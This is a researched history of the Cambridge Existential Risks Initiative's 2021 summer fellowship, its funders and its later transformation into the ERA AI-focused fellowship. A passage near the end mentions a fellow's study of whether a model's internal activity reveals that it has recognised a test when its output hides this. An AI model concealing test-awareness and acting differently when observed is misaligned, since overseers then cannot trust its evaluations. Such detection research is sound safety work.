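# The Founding of the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative and Its First Summer Fellowship, 2021

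## Why a student existential-risk group started in Cambridge in 2021

Nandini Shiralkar, an undergraduate at the University of Cambridge, founded the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI) as a project at the university in April 2021. Its main activity was a paid Summer Research Fellowship, in which students and early-career researchers worked with a mentor on a project about existential risk. The first fellowship had ten participants and ran online for eight weeks in the summer of 2021, supported by a $50,450 grant. A separate organisation took over the fellowship from 2023.

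An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently destroying humanity's future potential. The usual candidates are pandemics, advanced artificial intelligence, nuclear war and extreme climate change. Ordinary disaster planning relies heavily on experience of earlier disasters, but nobody has experience of an existential one. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge research centre, argued in its *Written evidence (RSK0063)* to the UK Parliament that floods, earthquakes and terrorist attacks happen often enough for governments to assess them, while extreme risks are complex and unprecedented, and any response has to come before the loss is irreversible.

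Much of the money and many of the organisers for this work in 2021 came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Most of the funders and student groups below were part of EA or had close ties to it.

### What Cambridge already had

In 2011 the philosopher Huw Price shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who spent much of his time trying to persuade people to take the risk from AI more seriously. Price told the story in the Future of Life Institute's *Playing with Technological Dominoes*. The meeting led the two men to found CSER in 2012 with Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal. They wanted, in words CSER still quotes, "to steer a small fraction of Cambridge's great intellectual resources" towards the survival of the species. The first postdoctoral researchers arrived in September 2015, and the full-time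 team later grew to fourteen.

CSER was a centre for professional researchers. Between May and September 2021, according to CSER (2022), its staff published twelve papers and five policy reports, and its executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, met a cabinet minister to discuss resilience to extreme risks. Staff also took part in events with other groups in the field, including the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI). The centre's summary of those months doesn't mention CERI or training undergraduates. The summary lists only highlights, so CSER may have helped informally, but teaching beginners was plainly not its purpose.

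Technical AI safety was becoming established at the university at about the same time. David Krueger, a newly appointed member of the AI faculty, was setting up a research group on deep learning and AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. The May 2021 report of the Long-Term Future Fund, an EA fund that supports individuals and small projects, lists a grant for the group's computing and researchers' salaries. The fund manager who assessed the grant thought Cambridge was a good place for such a lab and knew of only one university group with a critical mass of people working on the subject.

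Cambridge also had a local effective altruism group, EA Cambridge. By September 2022 it had seminar programmes, including one on the safety of artificial general intelligence (Aldred, 2022, *CERI Research Symposium Presentations (incl. Youtube links)*), but it is less clear how much of that teaching was already running in April 2021. EA Cambridge also gave CERI practical help by receiving the grant for CERI's first fellowship when CERI was only a few months old.

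So a Cambridge student who became interested in existential risk in early 2021 could listen to eminent people and talk to other students about it. Paid, supervised summer research was harder to find, in Cambridge or elsewhere.

### A summer with few places

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre in Oxford, had run a summer fellowship for new researchers but did not open one in 2021. When SERI's organisers advertised their own programme that April, they said that junior researchers had few such openings that summer and called the absence of FHI's fellowship the most notable gap. FHI staff offered to help run the Stanford programme instead.

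SERI started its summer research programme in 2020, for Stanford students only. In 2021 it opened the programme to applicants worldwide as a ten-week virtual internship. The organisers had postponed the application deadline to 21 April because they were busy with a conference on 17 and 18 April, whose speakers included the AI researcher Stuart Russell and Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the New START nuclear treaty. Interns worked with mentors on projects meant to reduce existential risk. One earlier project was a study of the nuclear hotline, according to Founders Pledge's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*.

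The money for stipends came from Open Philanthropy, a large US funder now called Coefficient Giving. It recommended a grant of $210,000, paid through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a separate organisation it had already funded, including in January 2020. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* dates the award to May 2021, while Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* dates it to March 2021. One may be the date of the decision and the other the date of the payment. Either way, SERI had Open Philanthropy's backing for its summer programme before CERI's first fellows began work in July.

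Demand for research fellowships was strong. Zhonghao He, a research fellow at SERI from June 2021, reports in a CV (2025) being selected from over 300 applicants. In the neighbouring field of wellbeing research, the Happier Lives Institute took six people from more than 60 applications for its own first summer fellowship that year (*Meet our 2021 Summer Research Fellows*, 2021). These figures somewhat overstate the shortage, because people in these fields were advised to apply to many programmes at once and the same person could easily be counted more than once. Nobody seems to have established how many separate people went without a place.

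The Swiss case is better evidence. The Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI), a new project of Effective Altruism Switzerland, also ran its first summer research programme in 2021. When the Long-Term Future Fund first assessed it, planning was at an early stage and CHERI still needed more advisers. The fund manager also doubted that many promising students at Swiss universities would be left after SERI and other programmes open to applicants from anywhere had made their choices. This doubt proved wrong, or at least irrelevant, because CHERI ended up open to candidates from elsewhere in Europe, and the same fund manager later had the impression that global demand that summer had been higher than expected.

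A second grant followed, for four extra students. Other summer programmes had run out of room and had referred them to CHERI, which had told them it could take them but might not be able to pay them. In the fund's next report, *July 2021*, its chair, Asya Bergal, explained the decision to cover their stipends, working hours and retreat costs. Bergal thought it plausible that, with FHI's programme cancelled, there were too few summer places for students who might turn out to be very strong researchers. Bergal was unsure how good such a new programme would be, but thought some students could benefit simply from a somewhat structured environment for research.

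There were only four students, but their cases show what an application count cannot, that one programme had thought these particular people worth recommending to another and that there was no paid place for them until a funder stepped in.

Rethink Priorities, the Legal Priorities Project and the Center on Long-Term Risk, all research organisations with ties to effective altruism, had their own internships or fellowships, though not all of them were necessarily open that spring. Several focused on a particular subject, such as law. Fewer programmes remained that let a beginner choose almost any existential risk and try out research on it for a summer.

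Supervisors were scarce as well as places. When the Long-Term Future Fund assessed Krueger's lab, it treated mentorship as a major bottleneck on the growth of AI safety, though one that might ease as more senior researchers graduated. A new programme in the same city as CSER would have had an advantage in finding supervisors. Shiralkar was a student in Cambridge, and there is no sign that she picked the city for that advantage.

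Money was becoming easier to find, which made 2021 a good year for a student with a plan but no track record to apply for a grant. The Long-Term Future Fund had spent $1.4 million in 2020 and expected to be able to spend between $3 million and $8 million in 2021. The EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports projects that serve the effective altruism community and paid the grant for CERI's fellows, was growing at a similar rate. *May-August 2021* (Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2021) suggested that the Infrastructure Fund's work was limited more by the supply of good project ideas and people to found them than by its managers' time for vetting applications.

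### The founding

Shiralkar founded CERI in the first year of her engineering degree at Trinity College. Trinity's *Engineering student Nandini Shiralkar wins VC's Social Impact Award 2022* reports that she came to Cambridge just as the pandemic sent everyone home, and that lockdown gave her time to think and plan. The initiative began in her bedroom, according to *Nandini Shiralkar*, a 2022 profile by Cambridge's Department of Engineering. By July 2021, about three months after founding the group, she was welcoming the first fellows to its main programme.

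Shiralkar (2022) gave her fullest statement of CERI's aims at the end of 2022, in *Announcing ERA*. She wrote that CERI set out to reduce existential risk by raising awareness of it and promoting research, with the summer fellowship as its flagship. Earlier that year, the Department of Engineering's description had focused more on careers. It gave the aim as creating opportunities for students and young professionals across the world to research problems such as AI safety and extreme climate change, and included improving the "junior research career pipeline" among Shiralkar's goals. By 2023 the emphasis had moved further toward careers. In *Introducing the Insights of an ERA Forum Sequence*, Shiralkar, posting as nandini (2023), described the mission at the founding in 2021 as growing the field of existential-risk research through training, mentorship and funding for junior researchers.

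The three versions are compatible, but all date from more than a year after the founding, when the fellowship had become by far CERI's biggest activity. Someone looking back from 2022 or 2023 would naturally describe the group as a training scheme for researchers. The public-awareness half of the aim appears in the 2022 statement but not the 2023 one, and it may have mattered more in April 2021 than the later accounts suggest.

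Shiralkar has been consistent about her motives. In 2022 she told the college and the department that she felt "intrinsically motivated" to ensure a flourishing future. She gave a more specific reason in an interview for Trinity College, Cambridge's *Aspiring existential risk researchers complete summer fellowship programme* (2023). She said that people who think about global risks tend to leave out the most extreme ones, which threaten all of humanity, and that even a small chance of such an outcome is significant enough that somebody should be working on it. This is the standard argument for the field, and it is also a reason to address the shortage of summer places. If too few people work on the worst risks, it is reasonable for a student to build a programme that produces more researchers.

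Shiralkar is the only organiser of CERI's first year whose role is documented. Trinity College, Cambridge mentions a "student leadership team", and Cambridge's Department of Engineering counts a team of twelve, but both are describing CERI in 2022 and neither names any other member. Both articles mark a prize that the university gave to Shiralkar, and such articles tend to say little about colleagues. In the college's article, Ó hÉigeartaigh praised her for building a remarkable team "in just a year", which also describes the team at the end of that year. Shiralkar thanked seven people for feedback on her announcement of the 2022 fellowship, but this doesn't show that any of them helped organise CERI in 2021.

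The timing of CSER's involvement is also unclear. Ó hÉigeartaigh said in 2022 that he was delighted the centre had been able to support her work. He called the 2021 programme a great success and was impressed by its fellows, so he clearly knew it well. The college lists Rees among the people she had built relationships with. Neither Ó hÉigeartaigh nor the college says when the centre's support began or what it consisted of in the first few months.

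### How far SERI was the model

CERI clearly resembled Stanford's SERI. Their names differ by little more than the university, and within months CERI was running a remote summer programme in which beginners worked on existential risks with mentors. SERI had been advertising the same kind of programme worldwide in the month CERI was founded, so Shiralkar had very probably heard of it.

The idea that CERI was modelled on SERI is still an inference. Shiralkar's *Announcing ERA*, the Trinity and engineering articles and the funder's report all cover CERI's origins or its first fellowship, but none describes SERI as the model. Shiralkar mentions SERI only in a list of groups whose names people kept mixing up: CHERI, CERI, SERI, BERI and LERI. She found this "just very confusing" and gave it as a reason for renaming the fellowship. The list also weakens the argument from the name. BERI was using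 the same formula in Berkeley and receiving Open Philanthropy money by January 2020, before SERI had run its first summer programme, so a founder in 2021 could have taken "Existential Risks Initiative" as the usual name for this sort of group without thinking of Stanford in particular.

The format is also weak evidence that CERI followed SERI's model. CERI's fellowship ran for eight weeks, as did the Happier Lives Institute's that same summer, while SERI's ran for ten. The pandemic is enough to explain working online in 2021. Daniel and colleagues, who managed the EA Infrastructure Fund, did not mention SERI when they compared CERI's programme with others. They based their optimism on similar programmes that FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism, an organisation that supports the movement, had run in previous years.

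FHI researchers helped to run SERI's 2021 programme, so a feature that CERI shared with SERI might have originated in Oxford and reached CERI either directly or through SERI. CERI and SERI had dealings later, since a 2022 survey covered the fellows of SERI, CHERI and CERI together, but that does not show what Shiralkar was drawing on in April 2021. SERI was most likely a close and recent example of a kind of programme that people in the field already knew how to run. Only Shiralkar or another early organiser could say whether she copied it deliberately.

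## How the first fellowship worked and who paid for it

Between April and July 2021, Shiralkar had to find applicants, choose ten of them and arrange supervision. In a later online comment, she recalled that when she founded CERI she wrote a strategy document about its main goal and the project's risks, which the group still used in its meetings. She advised other organisers to spend at least 5% of their time on the same exercise.

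She had some help. CERI grew from six people to twelve while preparing for 2022, so about six people were probably involved by the end of the first summer. It is unclear how many of them were involved in the spring, or who did what.

### From the call to the closing talks

CERI's 2021 call for applicants does not seem to have survived. SERI's call, posted that April, gave the length of the programme and the deadline, linked to advice on choosing a project and invited applicants to office hours to discuss their ideas (SERI, 2021). CERI may have done something similar, but without its call there is no way to tell when applications closed, whether people outside Cambridge could apply or what pay CERI offered.

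CERI probably recruited late, since SERI's applications closed in the month Shiralkar founded CERI. A late start may have helped, because full programmes were referring students elsewhere that summer, but there is no evidence that any of CERI's fellows were referred this way.

No source gives the number of applicants in 2021, the selection criteria or the names of the people who chose the ten fellows. CERI's essay questions, interviews and 650 or more applications all date from 2022, and the 2021 process was not necessarily a smaller version of the same one. Shiralkar wrote that the team developed "a completely different model" for the fellowship after reflecting on the first summer. She was explaining why CERI had not recruited for 2022 in the autumn, when many students apply for finance internships. The team had also needed time to work out how research in each subject might reduce risk,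 compile lists of projects and write the application form. Some of this may have existed in a rougher form in 2021, but a new group probably could not have done all of it thoroughly in one spring.

The size of the group is much better established. Buck Shlegeris, who assessed the programme for the EA Infrastructure Fund, wrote of "the ten fellows", which suggests that the ten people the fund paid for were the whole group. In July 2023 nandini expected the fellowship to have supported more than 60 people by the end of that summer. Trinity College, Cambridge counted 31 fellows in 2023, and there were about 24 places in 2022, which leaves at least six for the first year. Ten fellows in 2021 would bring the total to about 65, consistent with nandini's estimate.

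No source from 2021 names a mentor or explains how CERI matched mentors with fellows. Every later description of the fellowship includes mentoring, and nandini listed it as part of CERI's mission from 2021, but Shlegeris doesn't mention it in a short description of the first programme. In 2022 CERI accepted fellows first and then paired them with mentors. Aldred published a long list of mentors for the 2022 fellows in September of that year. Some of them may have helped in 2021 too, and CSER would have been an obvious place to look for supervisors, but neither the list nor CSER's summary of its work in summer 2021 confirms either possibility.

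The fellows then spent eight weeks on research, taking part online. CERI's 2022 call on the Effective Altruism Forum prominently used the words "in-person", which fits a change of format between the two years. An eight-week programme that began in July would have ended between late August and late September. It is unknown whether the fellows worked full time or had any deadlines along the way. The project abstracts and midpoint presentations that nandini described were part of the 2023 programme.

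The only description of the fellows' subjects from 2021 is Shlegeris's broad statement that they did research on existential risks. By 2023 the fellowship had sorted its work into AI safety, biosecurity, climate, nuclear risk and "Misc & Meta". nandini listed these areas when describing everyone the programme had supported, so in principle the list covers the first ten fellows. But it is little evidence of what they worked on, because almost any project would fit under "Misc & Meta", and it doesn't show that CERI recruited by subject in its first year.

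At least some of the fellows gave talks at the end. Aldred wrote that recordings of CERI's 2021 and 2022 research symposiums were on the group's YouTube channel, but the post listed only the 2022 talks and gave no date, speakers or number of talks for the first symposium. The fellows were also surveyed, since Shlegeris relied partly on survey data when he later judged the programme.

### The grant and the reasons for it

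The EA Infrastructure Fund gave EA Cambridge $50,450 to pay ten fellows to take part in CERI's programme. Shlegeris, one of the five fund managers who wrote the round's report, evaluated the application. Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues chose the grant as one of the round's three highlights, along with a pair of grants for teaching effective altruism to school students and a pair for the forecasting platform Metaculus.

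Their reasons were more about the fellows than the research. They thought a summer programme of this kind could teach people more about effective altruism and let them find out whether research suited them. On that view, a summer could be worth paying for even if none of the projects led anywhere, because finding out in only eight weeks that research was a bad fit would be useful to a fellow. This also explains why a fund for building the effective altruism community would pay for research on existential risk.

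The evidence for these reasons was fairly weak. The managers relied on their impressions of similar programmes that the Centre for Effective Altruism and FHI had run in earlier years, and they cited no figures on what participants went on to do. Both organisations were also well established, while CERI was a student group only a few months old. A good summer at FHI was some reason to expect one at CERI, but it didn't show whether CERI could find good supervisors and keep ten people on track while they worked remotely.

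The managers said they were writing less about each grant than in the previous round because detailed write-ups took time away from assessing applications. They may well have known more than they published, and Shlegeris's two-sentence entry on CERI doesn't mean he gave the application little thought.

### When the money arrived

The dates for the grant are confusing. The report by Daniel and colleagues covers applications that reached the fund before 3 August 2021, and the managers made their decisions between May and August. EA Funds, which runs the Infrastructure Fund, lists the grant under October in its grants database. The copy of the report on the fund's website gives a payout date of 8 November. Taken literally, the last two dates would mean that CERI received the money only after its fellows had finished.

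The November date probably belongs to the report or to the fund's accounts, and is almost certainly not the day EA Cambridge was paid. It applies to every grant in the round, including one for someone to spend the summer living with student organisers in Oxford and another for a course held in October. It is unlikely that all of these people waited until November for their money.

The October date is harder to explain away because it is attached to this particular grant. It could be the date somebody entered the grant in the database or the date the transfer went through. If it was the transfer, either the fellows were paid late or EA Cambridge advanced the money. The fund did sometimes pay for things afterwards. For example, one grant in the same round partly reimbursed a therapist for discounts given over the previous year.

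When the fund approved the grant mattered more to the fellows than when it sent the money. The published dates allow for approval in May or June, in which case CERI could have promised pay before anyone started work. They also allow for approval in August, in which case the fellows started without knowing whether this money would come.

### What $50,450 paid for

The grant comes to $5,045 for each of the ten fellows if divided equally, or about $631 a week for eight weeks. The largest of the fund's grants to local organisers in that round was $46,800 for one person's full-time salary for a year, or $900 a week. CERI's fellows therefore cost fairly little, at least if they were working full time.

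The $5,045 figure may not be what each fellow received. The managers described the grant in one place as money to pay the fellows and in another as support for the programme, and they published no budget. Part of the money could have gone on tax, transfer fees or small running costs, and fellows who worked different hours could have been paid different amounts. The sum is odd for a dollar stipend and may have started as a round number of pounds, since EA Cambridge is a British organisation.

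The programme may have cost more than $50,450. Pay for the fellows was probably by far the biggest expense, because an online fellowship needs no housing, travel or office. But organisers and mentors also gave their time, whether paid or as volunteers, and any events may have added to the cost. None of the published descriptions of the grant mentions paying organisers or mentors.

Open Philanthropy does not appear to have funded CERI directly in 2021, though it is the obvious candidate for a second funder, if there was one, because it was already paying for SERI's stipends that summer. When it announced its 2023 grant for the fellowship, it mentioned its support from March 2022 but nothing earlier. This is reasonably good evidence, because the foundation often listed previous grants in such announcements. For example, its description of the SERI grant, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, mentions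 two earlier ones.

The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page on CERI also lists no funding except Open Philanthropy's from 2022 onwards. This is much weaker evidence, because the page omits the Infrastructure Fund's grant and could just as easily have missed another small one.

Another possible funder was the Centre for Effective Altruism. Daniel and colleagues noted that all local groups could still ask it to fund operating costs, such as room hire and advertising, and specific projects, including fellowships. EA Cambridge could therefore have applied for extra help with CERI's programme, but there is no sign that it did. In these groups, a "fellowship" also often meant a discussion course rather than paid research. The Infrastructure Fund is the only confirmed funder of the first summer.

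### A good time to apply

The fund made 42 grants in the round, totaling $1,700,346. CERI's grant was about 3% of the money and somewhat above the average of roughly $40,000. The managers accepted 71% of applications, not counting those that were withdrawn or that they rejected without a full assessment. They admitted that this rate looked high at first glance, but after a quick review they tentatively stood by their decisions. The executive director of EA Funds did a spot check and thought only a very few of the grants fell below the bar for funding.

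Most applicants who got as far as a proper assessment in this round won a grant, so winning one was not, by itself, a great distinction. The managers' decision to highlight CERI's grant is better evidence of how much they liked the idea.

In May 2021 the fund also began to assess applications to pay the organisers of local, national and university groups, except in a few places that the Centre for Effective Altruism covered. Shlegeris led this work. The managers planned to handle applications from all local groups, whatever their subject, and gave groups focused on existential risk as an example. This may be why CERI's money came from the Infrastructure Fund, when the Long-Term Future Fund had paid for CHERI's very similar programme. But the policy doesn't fully explain the grant, because the managers listed it separately from those for local organisers, and it paid for people to do research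 rather than to run a group.

The fund also supported other summer programmes in the same round. It gave Rethink Priorities $14,228 towards research interns and visiting fellows. It also gave the Student Career Team $105,318, about $10,000 of which covered an overspend on a summer programme that Shlegeris thought had produced a lot of value. The managers clearly already believed in funding summer programmes for young people when CERI applied.

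The fund's managers were also spending faster than donors were giving. The fund expected to award more than $5 million in 2021, over 2.7 times as much as in 2020, while donations from January to November fell from $1.7 million to $1.4 million. By the time the managers wrote their report, they wanted to make more grants than they could fund. Open Philanthropy had given the fund $500,000, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of CSER, had given $699,000 through Survival and Flourishing. Some of that money may have reached CERI's fellows indirectly, but the managers didn't state when either donation arrived or which grants it paid for.

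## What the first fellows produced and what became of the programme

No written account of the 2021 fellowship from CERI, its funder or Trinity College names any of the ten fellows or describes a project. The recordings on CERI's YouTube channel are the most likely place to find names and projects, but CERI may not have posted every 2021 talk. According to Aldred, it left out at least five talks from its 2022 symposium because of "infohazards" (information that could help someone cause harm) or for other reasons. It is unknown whether any of the ten fellows turned their summer's work into a paper.

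Their later careers are just as hard to trace. ERA, which now runs the fellowship, lists 27 former fellows and their employers in *Alumni outcomes*. The employers include the UK AI Security Institute and RAND, but the list gives a fellowship year for only one person. At least seven were fellows in 2022 or 2023. The other twenty could include someone from 2021, but it is impossible to tell from the list. ERA has also published twelve comments from fellows about the programme, all from 2022 or later. The first ten fellows are a small fraction of the 200 or more so far, so their absence could easily be due to chance.

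### The funder's verdict and the training aim

In the report by Daniel and colleagues, Shlegeris, of the EA Infrastructure Fund, wrote that he thought the programme went well, based on survey data and his "rough sense of the fellows". The fund didn't publish the survey, so readers can't know what it asked or how many of the ten fellows answered. Shlegeris was also judging a grant he had handled himself. He was noticeably more positive about the Student Career Team's summer programme, for which he saw "solid evidence".

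His verdict is still worth something, because he seems to have known at least some of the fellows and had no obvious need to praise the programme. But he gave it within months of the end of the summer, when he could have known whether the fellows had enjoyed themselves and learned something, but not whether they would become researchers.

Papers may be the wrong measure of the programme. In September 2022 Aldred explained that CERI hoped to reduce risk more by training its fellows for useful careers than through their summer work. In 2023 Shiralkar told Trinity College, Cambridge that some fellows would publish their research but that this was not the main aim.

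CERI had put it differently in its spring 2022 call for applicants, which described the best possible project as one that slightly lowered the chance of extinction or permanent collapse, and called learning and testing one's fit for research a "secondary goal". The emphasis may have changed during 2022, or the organisers may never have had a very settled view. The funder's reasons for supporting the first summer are a better guide to its purpose than either statement, and they did not depend on anyone publishing a paper. The proper test would be what the ten fellows did next, but nobody seems to have published a follow-up.

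### A much bigger second summer

In March 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $509,543 for that year's fellowship, about ten times the 2021 grant. The award text, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative*, describes the money as support for outreach projects that would enlarge the community of people trying to improve the long-term future. Open Philanthropy, like the Infrastructure Fund, was therefore funding people at least as much as research. Its total support may have been higher. The EA Forum's *Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative* puts it at nearly $750,000 by July 2022, which could mean a second grant or an increase to the first.

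The size of the grant suggests that Open Philanthropy had heard nothing alarming about the first summer. But the funder has not published an opinion of the 2021 programme, and CERI's plans for 2022 were so different that it may have cared more about them.

About 24 fellows spent ten weeks in Cambridge, from 4 July to 9 September, living at Emmanuel College and sharing an office. Each received £5,600, then worth a little over $7,000, and CERI also covered travel, accommodation and food. Mentors could claim £40 an hour, according to the *Mentor Interest Form for the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative Summer Research Fellowship*.

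Someone involved with CERI wrote later that year that it had paid fellows "much more" than in 2021. If the first fellows had split their whole grant equally, pay would have risen by about 40% for the summer but only about 12% a week, because the second programme was two weeks longer. So the first ten may well have received less than an equal share. The programme's cost rose much faster than pay. The March grant alone came to about $21,000 per fellow, four times the 2021 figure. Housing, food, office space and paid mentors probably explain most of the difference.

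The second year's research is also much easier to trace. CSER's *CERI Fellows 2022* (2022) describes a project in which Hanna Pálya and Oscar Delaney evaluated existing guidance on how companies that make DNA to order should screen for misuse. Cheap, fast synthesis helps people develop vaccines and drugs, but it could also let someone recreate or modify an eliminated pathogen such as smallpox. On AI, Alexander Davies studied surprising ways in which neural networks generalise from their training, and Catherine Brewer examined how governments can use AI for surveillance. All four were fellows in 2022, so their work doesn't show what the first ten fellows did.

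### The argument over long applications

About 650 people applied to CERI in 2022, or 27 for every place. SERI had about 325 applications that summer and CHERI about 80. CERI's written application took around two hours, and two people assessed each one blind before the team chose whom to interview.

When Shiralkar announced the plans for 2023, a reader complained in the comments about how long the application had taken and suggested a shorter first round. The reader estimated that this would have saved 87 hours among the weakest fifth of applicants alone, if each had spent twenty minutes instead of an hour. The reader also knew people who had spent more than five hours on applications for similar fellowships and were frustrated to get no feedback.

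A successful applicant disagreed, explaining that writing a proposal had meant reading through research agendas to check that a vague idea filled a real gap. The applicant would probably have thought this time well spent even after a rejection, but admitted to possible bias. The organisers replied, also under *Announcing ERA*, that they had considered the trade-off and chosen a long form partly to help applicants explore the field. They added that several applicants had told them they learned something from filling it in.

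The complaint seems fair, and the reader's estimate was, if anything, low. At two hours each, 650 people spent about 1,300 hours on the written application. That is more than 32 working weeks, compared with the 240 weeks of research done by the 24 fellows. A short first round would have saved the weakest candidates most of that time, and the stronger ones would still have benefited from writing a proposal. ERA kept the essays, and in 2025 its selection process still began with essay-style questions, followed by two interviews.

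### What the 2022 fellows reported

The organisers of SERI, CHERI and CERI jointly surveyed their 2022 fellows at the beginning, middle and end of the summer. The results are the closest thing to systematic evidence of how a programme like CERI's affects its fellows. Of the 78 participants, 68 answered at least once and 50 answered the last survey. Fellows made up their own codes to keep their answers anonymous, but the codes linked only 25 of those 50 to an answer from the start of the summer. Findings about how individual fellows changed therefore rest on about a third of the participants.

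The survey's author had been involved with CERI since September 2021 and had helped design its application process, but had not helped run the fellowship day to day. This involvement is a reason for some caution, though the author did publish several results that were unfavourable to the programmes.

Fellows estimated how likely they were to spend at least five years in a job closely related to reducing existential risk. The average was about 0.8 at the start, which left little room for it to rise, and it did not measurably do so. CHERI's fellows gave lower estimates at the start and changed their minds more, in both directions. Four of them became much less likely to choose such a career.

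Fellows also rated how much the summer had improved their research skills, on a scale from 1 to 10 where 5 meant the gain they would expect from an academic research internship of the same length. The average was 5.7. If they judged correctly, these fairly new programmes did about as well as established ones. But 5.7 is very close to the middle of the scale, and fellows who had never done an academic internship had little to compare the summer with.

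Fellows named learning to do research, along with networking, as one of the most valuable parts of the summer, yet on average they felt no more comfortable taking on a long research project at the end than at the beginning. Readers disagreed about why. One wondered whether most fellows had already been comfortable. Others suggested that fellows had improved but had also discovered how hard research is, or that they had not improved and wanted to believe they had. A few fellows lost a lot of confidence, which fits the idea that they found research harder than they expected. On the other hand, fellows' comfort with entrepreneurial projects, which were not the programmes' main focus, rose more than their comfort with research. Self-ratings can't settle this, and the survey's author thought it would be interesting to ask the mentors.

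An organiser of a similar summer fellowship at the University of Chicago reported a very different result. About two-thirds of the fellows there were new to effective altruism or existential risk. The organiser said that those who had not known about existential risk before came to think the work was far more important, and that many now intended to go into it.

The most likely explanation is selection. Chicago advertised only to its own students, while CERI, as someone from CERI suggested in reply, had enough applicants to fill its places with people who were already committed. CHERI had deliberately accepted some people who knew less about the subject, hoping to make more difference to them. A popular programme may find excellent fellows but change few of their plans, because it can choose people who are already committed.

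The survey didn't include the 2021 fellows, whose programme was shorter, smaller and online. How committed they were when they started is also unknown, so they could have resembled either the Cambridge fellows of 2022 or the beginners in Chicago.

The results for remote fellows come closest to the situation of CERI's first fellows. By the end of summer 2022, remote fellows felt comfortable asking roughly four others for career help, compared with roughly ten for fellows who had met at least partly in person. They expected to stay in touch with two other fellows rather than five. CERI's first fellows may have made similarly few lasting contacts. But nearly all of the remote fellows in 2022 were at SERI, where others in the same programme worked together in person, and working remotely is probably worse when some of the group can meet.

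### From CERI to ERA

By the end of 2022 CERI had several projects besides the fellowship. Students ran some of them on their own, such as an introductory course on existential risks, but the fellowship also needed full-time staff. In December 2022 Shiralkar announced that a new non-profit project, the Existential Risk Alliance (ERA), would run the fellowship from 2023. CERI would become a Cambridge student group again, with local projects such as HackX. The split was sensible because the fellowship, with hundreds of applicants and a budget of at least half a million dollars, was too large for most student societies to manage.

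The organisers renamed CERI partly because people confused it with similarly named groups. Shiralkar also hoped the new name would reach different people, and she liked having a short acronym with positive associations. One reader would have kept "Cambridge" for its prestige. The organisers replied that they might want to run a similar programme elsewhere one day, and that the 2023 fellowship would keep Cambridge in its title.

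In practice there was a lot of continuity. Shiralkar led the new organisation, and in July 2023 nandini described ERA as "previously known as CERI". ERA now says Shiralkar founded it in 2021. That date is reasonable for the fellowship, but it can suggest that an organisation called ERA ran the first summer, when the name dates from the end of 2022.

Open Philanthropy continued its funding with a grant to ERA of £661,720 (about $822,620). Rethink Priorities helped with operations and acted as ERA's fiscal sponsor, so ERA operated as one of its projects. The fellowship went back to eight weeks, and *Announcing the ERA Cambridge Summer Research Fellowship* advertised a salary equivalent to £31,200 a year. This came to about £4,800 for the summer, less in total than in 2022 but slightly more per week.

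Three of the 2022 fellows returned to help run the 2023 programme. Delaney managed the biosecurity research, Gideon Futerman managed the climate research, and Pálya became community manager. This is one of the few cases where the programme visibly achieved its training aim, although the jobs were in the programme itself.

### The move to AI

The 2023 fellows still worked on a wide range of risks, including climate tipping points, new AI architectures and catastrophic biological risk. In 2024 ERA shifted its focus to AI safety and governance. ERA gives no reason for the change, but earlier fellows were already strongly interested in AI. In the 2022 survey, AI was by far the most common choice for the greatest existential risk, and climate change lost support over the summer.

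By 2025 the programme was called the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship. It accepted projects in technical AI safety, AI governance, and technical AI governance, which includes work on tools for checking whether developers are following rules. Severin Field's survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), came out of an ERA summer. It investigated why experts differ so much in their P(doom), slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. The experts answered questions about their familiarity with ideas from AI safety and read a short text, such as an account of how AI could become dangerous.

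ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* lists 24 people, all with projects on AI. Nicholas Grabar, for example, studied whether a model's internal activity can show that it has recognised a test when its output doesn't mention this. Joshua Obayomi asked whether reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, makes it cheaper to train a model across separate sites. The answer matters to governments that hope to verify AI agreements by monitoring large concentrations of chips.

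The fellows have changed too. More than 60% of the 2022 fellows were undergraduates, compared with about five of the 24 in 2026. The 2026 group included a former adviser to the Spanish prime minister's office and someone who had worked at Google for a decade. ERA still helps people enter the field, but many of them now have substantial work experience.

ERA has expanded beyond the summer fellowship and now lists 16 research managers. It also has programmes on AI security and on biological risks involving AI. Climate change and nuclear weapons, which had their own research managers in 2023, are no longer among its main subjects.
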